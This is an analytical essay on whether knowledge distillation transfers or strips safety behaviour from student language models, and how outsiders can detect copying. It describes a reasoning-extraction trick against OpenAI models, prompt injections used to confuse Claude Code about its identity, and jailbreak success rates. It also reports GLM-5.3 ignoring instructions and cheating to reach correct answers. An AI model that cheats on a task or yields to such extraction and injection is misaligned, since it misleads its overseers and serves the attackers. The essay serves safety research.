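Suppose a very safe teacher answers 10,000 questions about cooking and programming. None of the questions warrants a refusal, so the student trains only on helpful answers. The loss doesn't penalize the student for becoming worse at refusing. Fraser and colleagues found a similar decline without a teacher, after fine-tuning a small model on the human-written answers in Dolly.

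A control trained on the student's own answers or another teacher's splits the change in the refusal rate $R$ into two parts:

$$R_{\text{distilled}} - R_{\text{start}} = (R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{start}}) + (R_{\text{distilled}} - R_{\text{control}}).$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the refusal rate falls from 95% to 80% in the distilled student and to 82% in a control given the same training without this teacher. Then 13 of the 15 points would have been lost anyway, and only 2 are due to the teacher.

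### Harmless tasks and the prompt template

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026) measured the loss of safety in three teacher-student pairs, all instruction-tuned: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each student trained with LoRA for eight epochs on 11,435 Dolly examples. The training loss gave equal weight to SFT on Dolly's human-written answers and logit-level distillation from the teacher's token probabilities.

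The researchers trained each student with one of two prompt templates. The chat template adds the special markers that a chat model normally receives at the start and end of each speaker's turn. The plain template uses ordinary labels such as "Instruction" and "Response" instead. The main tests used the chat template for every student. As a control, the researchers also trained students without distillation, using only the human-written answers.

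The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each student complied.

| Student and test | Before training | Control, plain | Control, chat | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 17.8% or 28.7% (the study gives both) | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
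| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation with the chat template raised compliance in every row, by 4 to 35 points, but the control's compliance often rose as much. For Qwen on both tests, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the control trained with the chat template ended up slightly less safe than the distilled student. Comparing the distilled Gemma only with its starting model would have suggested that the teacher caused a 35-point rise in compliance on SORRY-Bench.

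Adding the teacher's probabilities weakened safety mainly on HarmBench, where the distilled Llama complied 17 points more often than its control and the distilled Gemma 6 points more. These differences depended on the exact loss. Reversing the direction of the divergence reduced both to about 4 points.

The control can't show the effect of learning from the teacher's answers alone, because half of the distillation loss still came from Dolly's human-written answers. It would be useful to add the control that Fraser and colleagues used, a student trained on its own answers.

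It is also unclear how safe the teachers were. The researchers describe them as ordinary instruction-tuned models but label them fine-tuned in one table. The instruction-following scores support the second description. The Llama teacher scored 30.4, compared with 20.2 for the original model and 30.3 for the same model after fine-tuning on Dolly with the chat template. That kind of fine-tuning raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the teachers were fine-tuned this way, the students may have learned from models that had already stopped refusing many unsafe requests.

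The plain template appears to protect refusal, but the students trained with it also learned less. Llama's instruction-following score rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat template but only to 24.8 with the plain one. The researchers argue that weaker learning can't explain the difference in safety. They point out that the distilled Llama trained with the plain template followed instructions less well than the control trained with the chat template, yet complied more often on HarmBench (29.8% against 22.5%). But their argument depends on the 29.8% figure, which is unstable and fell to 12.6% with the reversed divergence.

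In another experiment, the teacher and the student used different templates. The results for Gemma on SORRY-Bench were as follows.

| | Teacher uses plain template | Teacher uses chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses plain template | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student uses chat template | 18.3% | 51.4% |

In the table, changing either template alone slightly lowered compliance, while changing both raised it by 32 points. This pattern fits an interaction between the templates better than the researchers' conclusion that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. It is unknown why a mismatch would protect the student.

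The template used for testing also matters. When tested with the plain template, students distilled with it were much less safe than their starting models, with compliance on SORRY-Bench 13 points higher for Qwen, 15 for Llama and 21 for Gemma. The researchers suggest training with the plain template and deploying with the chat template. That might work for a company that controls how prompts reach its model, but anyone who downloads the weights can use either template.

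Distillation with the chat template also changed the models internally. Each model has a "refusal direction", found by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between a student's direction and its starting model's was 0.53 to 0.75 after training with the chat template, and at least 0.97 with the plain template. The loss of refusal is therefore more than a change in wording, but these measurements don't separate the teacher's effect from the effect of the Dolly answers.

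### Imitating a teacher's safe answers

Distillation can weaken refusal even when the training data is full of refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026) used o1-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, as the teacher. o1-mini answered about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset, and three instruction-tuned students trained on the answers for two epochs with LoRA. The students imitated o1-mini's outputs because OpenAI did not make its token probabilities available.

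The researchers tested the students on the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, which also covers ten languages, some of which were not in the training data. GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (gibberish or irrelevant). The table gives the share labeled unsafe.

| Student | Before distillation | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
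| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher's rate of unsafe answers was 3.1%, lower than any student's before distillation. Gemma became about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer by imitating a model safer than itself. Its rate averaged 19.7% over several training seeds, so the increase wasn't due to one unlucky run. Qwen's smaller increase was also significant, but Llama's was not. For Gemma, full fine-tuning gave nearly the same result as LoRA. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

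The researchers attribute much of the problem to "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini handled a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing outright. Examples include controversial history, unsafe role-play and multiple-choice questions about which response is safe. A judge model labeled 33% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases and 57% as simple refusals. Training only on the simple refusals left Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation and reduced Gemma's increase from 16.6 points to 7.0 points.

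The boundary answers are a plausible cause, but removing them also left much less training data. Deleting the same number of answers at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from shorter training. The remaining data was also more uniform, and a student trained only on refusals may start refusing harmless requests. The students trained on the remaining data didn't refuse everything, since their accuracy on grade-school math problems was similar to that of students trained on all the answers. Both sets of students were worse at math than their starting models.

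The researchers also suggest that the students amplified flaws in the teacher. Because the researchers treated o1-mini's answers as correct, any unsafe ones may have stayed in the training data. If o1-mini gave unsafe answers at the same rate as on MultiJail (3.1%), nearly 900 of its answers to the 28,000 prompts would have been unsafe. Replacing those answers with refusals would test this explanation. Training the students on their own answers to the same prompts would show how much damage the fine-tuning does regardless of teacher.

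Some of the increase in unsafe answers may reflect better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's answers to the Swahili prompts were invalid. That share fell somewhat afterwards, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Qwen may have been just as inclined to comply before distillation but unable to write a usable answer. Llama's drop in safe answers, by contrast, came mostly from an increase in invalid ones.

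### Distilling safety reasoning

A teacher's answers can also improve the safety of a student that already refuses harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a method that teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. Each teacher saw the relevant policies while responding to harmful and harmless prompts. A judge model filtered the teachers' reasoning and final answers, and the students trained on what remained without seeing the policies.

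The seven teachers were QwQ-32B and six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The six students were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (four sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Pathmanathan and Huang tried all 42 pairings.

Two of the students were tested against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. Distillation lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B. The students were compared with their starting models, so the gains can't be credited to the teachers specifically. Practice at reasoning about safety might have helped the students regardless of who wrote the examples.

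Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't always safer. Small teachers reduced their students' general ability more. The strongest student, Qwen2.5-14B, lost about half of its measured ability after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students also remained inconsistent. For many of the harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, most of eight sampled answers were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe answers came from habits of the starting model that distillation had left in place. They tested this idea with a procedure for choosing among the eight:

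1. Run the prompt and one of the answers through both the distilled student and its starting model.
2. Record each model's internal activations at the last token, $h_{\text{student}}$ and $h_{\text{start}}$, from the same layer.
3. Compute their cosine similarity,

$$s = \frac{h_{\text{student}} \cdot h_{\text{start}}}{\lVert h_{\text{student}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{start}} \rVert}.$$

4. Repeat for all eight answers and return the one with the lowest $s$.

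Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, meaning the student processed them more like its starting model did. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity at layer 12 cut attack success by about a third on average. The figures below are relative reductions, so a 30% reduction would lower a 20% rate to 14%.

| Model and method of choosing | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
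| After distillation, lowest similarity | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| After distillation, random choice | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, lowest similarity | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| After ordinary instruction tuning, lowest similarity | 0.8% | −0.5% | 2.3% |

The effect held after reinforcement learning for safety, even though this training rewarded safe answers directly. An alternative version chose the answer for which the two models' token probabilities differed most, but after reinforcement learning it made the students less safe on two of the three tests. Choosing by internal similarity lowered math scores by 7.6% and general knowledge scores by 11.4% after distillation.

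Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to the starting model, but similarity alone doesn't establish where a behavior came from. The distilled students learned a style of reasoned refusal that their starting models had never used. Answers in that style might have low similarity because training changed how the student processes them. Picking the least similar answer would then favor refusals, whatever the origin of the unsafe answers. The near-zero effect in ordinary instruction-tuned models fits this explanation, because those models had not learned that style.

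A more direct test would train two starting models that fail on different requests on the same teacher's answers. If each student kept failing where its own starting model had failed, the attribution would be much stronger. The 42 pairings already include different students of the same teacher, so comparing which prompts they fail on would be a good start.

### A clash over inherited censorship

The studies so far concern whether a student keeps or loses refusals. CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, asked whether a student picks up a bad habit from its teacher. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). The student already had safety training. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists scores above 0.99 out of 1 for the 120B model on avoiding hateful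 content and self-harm instructions.

To measure censorship, CTGT paired questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with similar questions about other countries. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor. Four judge models rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100. The difference in ratings within each pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular or difficult subjects in general.

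Across 76 pairs on political subjects, the teacher's answers were on average 45.5 points more censored when the question concerned China. The difference was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and −1.4 for the student taught by DeepSeek. CTGT also trained a version on GPT-OSS's own corrected reasoning, the kind of control the multilingual study lacked. The difference for that version was 0.3 points, so neither fine-tuning nor the teacher had a visible effect on censorship. As Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out, CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not test general safety behavior.

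*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports the opposite result from an experiment with Llama. The student denied about 35% of documented facts on sensitive Chinese subjects. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Student's earlier training | Instruction and safety training | Pretraining only |
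| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Subject of the training prompts | Finance | Broad mix |
| Number of training prompts | 220 | About 20,000 |
| What the student learned from | Short corrections to its reasoning | Whole answers |
| Censorship inherited | None detected | Substantial |

In cgorlla's post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT says that training covered only the 100 tokens after each correction. A reader in the discussion below the post quotes the company's figure of 220 prompts. GPT-OSS may therefore have seen too little of DeepSeek's writing to pick up its habits, whether or not its earlier training protected it.

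Any of the three most obvious differences could explain the conflicting results. A pretrained Llama has no settled way of answering as an assistant, so it may adopt Qwen's, including the censorship, whereas GPT-OSS already had its own. Finance problems may reveal little about how a teacher treats politics, while a broad set of prompts includes some political ones. GPT-OSS is also 40 times the size of the Llama student, and a larger model may need more training to change its behavior. The subliminal learning that Anthropic described doesn't help explain the difference, because neither student shared a base model with its teacher.

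Other experiments show that none of these three factors reliably blocks inheritance. Conmy's Nemotron student picked up blackmail despite its size and earlier chat training, and training on unrelated questions gave Tang and Yen's instruction-tuned students their teachers' attitudes toward harm. Those traits may spread more easily than censorship, so the results don't show that CTGT's test missed something.

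Separating the explanations would take experiments that change one thing at a time. Training the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B on the same 20,000 Qwen answers would test the effect of earlier post-training. Training the pretrained version on 20,000 of Qwen's answers to finance problems would test the effect of subject matter. Repeating Conmy's original experiment with a larger pretrained Llama would test the effect of model size.

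## What outsiders can infer about models trained on another company's outputs

CTGT and Conmy reached opposite results on censorship, but both named their teacher, student and data, so other researchers can look for the reason. When one company trains on another's outputs without permission, outsiders usually have only the finished model. They may not know which model was the teacher, how much and what kind of data was copied, or what later safety training the model received, if any. They may also lack the checkpoints between training stages.

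Even government investigators' reports leave large gaps. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed, and Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may have learned from some of these models, but the list doesn't show which teacher, if any, supplied refusals.

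Nearly all of the alleged copying is output imitation, as Toner (2026) described it in testimony to the US Senate. The one possible exception involves Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have used that model's token probabilities as well as its text.

### Several explanations for one refusal rate

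Suppose a suspected student refuses 60% of harmful requests and its supposed teacher refuses 95%. The teacher outputs used to train the student may have contained no refusals. The student may instead have copied some refusals but had weak safety training of its own, or later training may have weakened a once-strong tendency to refuse. The table gives invented refusal rates for each case.

| Explanation | Starting model | After imitation | After own safety training | Finished model |
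|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied data without refusals | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Weak own safety training | 20% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Later training eroded refusal | 20% | 55% | 92% | 60% |

An outsider sees only the last column, the results for the final model. Results from the intermediate checkpoints would distinguish the three cases but wouldn't prove the cause. Proving the first explanation would require restoring the teacher's refusals to the data and retraining the student.

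The explanations can also combine. Missing refusals in the copied data can't by themselves produce a low final refusal rate, because strong safety training afterwards would have made up for them. In the first row, the developer's own training added 40 points, but that wasn't enough to make up for the missing refusals.

If the accusing company has kept the suspicious exchanges, it can calculate what share of its model's answers were refusals. A near-zero share would support the first explanation. A larger share would be less informative, because the copier could have deleted the refusals before training. The company could also train one of its own pretrained models on the logged answers and measure how often it refuses before and after.

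The teacher's 95% may partly reflect filters that block harmful answers before they reach the user. A student can't learn the filters' rules directly, because its training data contains only the answers that got through and perhaps some stock refusals. There could therefore be a gap between the two models even if the student perfectly imitated every answer in that data.

### The case that copying leaves safeguards behind

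The strongest claim comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which states that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, then says more cautiously that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is more cautious still, warning that copiers can replicate capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

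In February, Anthropic reported that it had used IP addresses, request metadata and other technical signs to trace the accounts copying its models. The prompts from these accounts targeted reasoning, coding, tool use and similar skills. Anthropic did not report testing refusals in any model trained on those models' outputs.

The choice of targets gives some support to the idea that the copied data contained few refusals. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Someone who asks Claude for millions of coding solutions will collect few responses about nerve agents. This argument covers only the copied data, so the student's later safety training could still have been good or bad.

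Two of the uses that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek make it harder to separate inherited behavior from the student's own safety training. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If any of that grading covered harmful requests, Claude contributed to what would look like the student's own safety training. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, which Anthropic thinks were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. If so, the student would learn a habit from Claude's text because DeepSeek had asked for it, whether or not Claude had the habit itself.

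By October, Anthropic's claim was about what developers release. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that companies using distillation have in practice released models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This version is easier to test and doesn't depend on whether safety behavior passes from teacher to student. Anthropic's example is Zhipu (Z.ai), which it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

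Anthropic had tested a Zhipu model two weeks earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, though that may partly reflect protections outside the model. These results are evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse, although they come from the company accusing Zhipu of distillation. They can't show that distillation is the cause, because there is no version of GLM-5.3 that learned nothing from US models to compare it with.

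OpenAI's statements focus on the model's hidden reasoning, which it writes before answering and which users normally see only in summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) says that operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing this reasoning in visible form. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt and transcribe it. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28.

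OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. Even if the attribution is right, the surge came too late to explain Moonshot's Kimi K3, which British and American evaluators had tested by July 24.

In November, OpenAI argued more directly that distillation is a safety problem. Its post *Combatting adversarial distillation* has a section on why. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), summarizes the argument as saying that distillation copies capabilities but loses the expensive guardrails. OpenAI also trained two students from the same base model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users can see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks after SFT. According to O’Shei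 (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the advantage also held after light reinforcement learning.

This design would suit a safety test because the two students differ only in what they copied. But the reported results concern capability, and the effect on refusal is uncertain. Training on the teacher's exact reasoning might make a student better at cyberattacks without making it more willing to refuse them. That reasoning might also include the teacher's thinking about whether to help, and Pathmanathan and Huang found that training on a teacher's reasoning about safety policies made students more resistant to attack. In that case, hiding the reasoning could keep a copier from acquiring safety behavior as well as skill.

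Both companies also report success at limiting extraction. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's internal test for extracting protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says its new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If these claims hold, researchers could check whether the accused companies' later models refuse more or less than their earlier ones. The comparison would be weak, because those companies can switch to other teacher models and will change much else between models.

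### Doubts about how much copying contributes

The accused developers have said little in public. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot did not respond to its request for comment. DeepSeek told the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. If that account is right, R1 could have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits, including its way of refusing, without any campaign to extract them.

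Other skeptics focus less on whether copying happens than on how much it matters. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. According to an article in Just Security, extraction is a security concern, but the capability gain is difficult to measure from outside. The gain probably varies with the skill, the model's design and the company doing the copying.

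In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, calls distillation an industry-standard technique. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed ones. The instruct version of Olmo 3 7B rarely gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, so students of outside models don't always lack safeguards. The training computation is the same whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission, but permission may matter indirectly if companies that copy in secret also tend to spend less on safety.

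Outputs that contribute little to a model's capability may still contribute more to its safety behavior. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had used them all in an SFT set the size of the one for Olmo 3's reasoning version, they would have made up 6–7% of it. In Google DeepMind's experiment, changing the teacher on about that share of prompts was enough to add or remove blackmail and date confusion. But Google DeepMind chose those prompts because they related to the traits, so 150,000 exchanges about unrelated skills could have much less effect.

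### The early imitation models

The belief that imitation copies a teacher's manner more easily than its ability goes back to models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its factual accuracy, and more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well.

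In an early study, Gudibande and colleagues found that student models with no separate safety training produced less toxic output as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. This is evidence against the claim that copying removes safeguards. They measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model to write offensive continuations, and attributed the drop to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT did. They concluded that imitation could be a good way to obtain harmless behavior.

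Developers who train on another model's outputs could also leave out its safety behavior. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford described deleting refusals from the ChatGPT-written data used for the WizardLM model and training on the rest, so that the new model would comply. His and Gudibande's student models had broadly the same teacher, and their difference in refusal came mostly from which answers the developers kept in the training data.

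Later work has revised both of the 2023 findings. The experiment with exact reasoning traces suggests that output imitation can now transfer substantial skill, at least in areas the data covers. The safety result depends on the student and the test. Gudibande and colleagues started from pretrained models that had few refusals to lose, whereas the students trained on o1-mini's outputs were already instruction-tuned, and two of the three became significantly less safe. A model can also avoid offensive language and still explain how to make a weapon, so low toxicity is weak evidence of a low attack success rate.

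### Identifying the teacher

Sometimes a model identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude when another company made it. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such slips to test for distillation. They used jailbreak prompts to get models to contradict their official identity and also compared the models' answers with those of a GPT model. Most of the well-known models they tested showed strong signs of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as exceptions. They had no confirmed list of the models' teachers to check against, so they couldn't measure the method's accuracy on these models.

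A model can misidentify itself as another model because its training data included public web pages containing that model's conversations. A company that trains on another model's outputs can also prevent this mistake. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Answers collected this way could already contain the student model's name.

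Style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and much of the signal survived when another model rewrote or translated the text. But identifying which model wrote a text is easier than identifying that model's teacher. A student's style also reflects its starting model and all its other training data.

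Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model's teacher can be identified from the student's outputs in *Who Taught You That?*, using students whose teachers they knew. Overlap in exact word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher. Patterns in the order of parts of speech worked better, because the students had picked up sentence structures their teachers often used. Such a classifier can only select from a list of candidates, so if the real teacher is missing, it will select the closest match on the list.

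A third approach tests lineage statistically. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare how often two models choose the same next token with how often unrelated models do. If the agreement is significantly higher, they conclude that one model derives from the other. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. Those descendants had inherited their parent's weights, for example through fine-tuning, so the published accuracy doesn't apply to a student that learned only from a closed model's text and has different weights.

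Any such figure also depends on what share of the suspected models are actually students. Suppose a test detects 85% of students and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If half of the suspected models are students, 94% of the flagged models will be students, but fewer than half of the flagged models will be if only one in twenty suspected models is a student.

### Why proof of copying doesn't settle the safety question

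Even a perfect detector would identify only the teacher, not whether the student inherited the teacher's safety behavior. Experiments with known teachers have found that students do not always inherit it. The students in *SafeSteer* did not pick up their teacher's over-refusal, and CTGT's student did not detectably pick up DeepSeek's censorship.

Conmy's student model still expressed negative emotion after it had stopped identifying as Gemma, and the attitude toward harm in Tang and Yen's experiment survived paraphrasing. A developer who disguised the source of its training data could therefore still produce a model with the teacher's faults.

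Comparing which requests each model refuses would be more informative than comparing overall refusal rates. Suppose a suspected teacher refuses 50 borderline requests that most other models answer. If the suspected student refuses 40 of them, and comparable models with no known link to the teacher refuse about 10, some connection is likely, though it could be a public safety dataset that both developers used. Shared jailbreak failures can also mislead, because Chang and colleagues' results suggest that they may come from a shared starting model rather than from a teacher.

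### Independent tests of suspected students

Several outside groups have tested these models, though often for capability rather than safety. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability in a British and American study, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. A model with a low score is less dangerous, but the score doesn't measure how often it refuses.

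The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured refusal in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1 from May 2025, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

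The gap is far too large to be noise, and it matters to anyone choosing a model. But it doesn't measure how much of a teacher's safety behavior was lost, because most of the reference models, including GPT-5, came out after the R1 version that CAISI tested and so can't have been its teachers. All three explanations for a low refusal rate fit the result, and DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning for reasoning could also have contributed.

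*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) compared Kimi, another suspected student, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi had similar capabilities in areas with both civilian and military uses but refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This pattern would be expected if a company had copied skills without safeguards, but also if it had developed the skills itself and spent little on safety training. To distinguish between these explanations, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would have to test a version trained without any data copied from other companies' models.

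It is no easier for outsiders to work out where a model's disposition came from. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The model completed 3 of 13 multistage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as cheating. GLM-5.3 could have learned to cheat from a teacher's answers, or equally from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning, if the scoring rewarded correct answers however the model obtained them. Testing GLM-5.3 just before and just after that stage would show whether the cheating was already there, but outsiders would need Zhipu to provide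 the earlier checkpoint.
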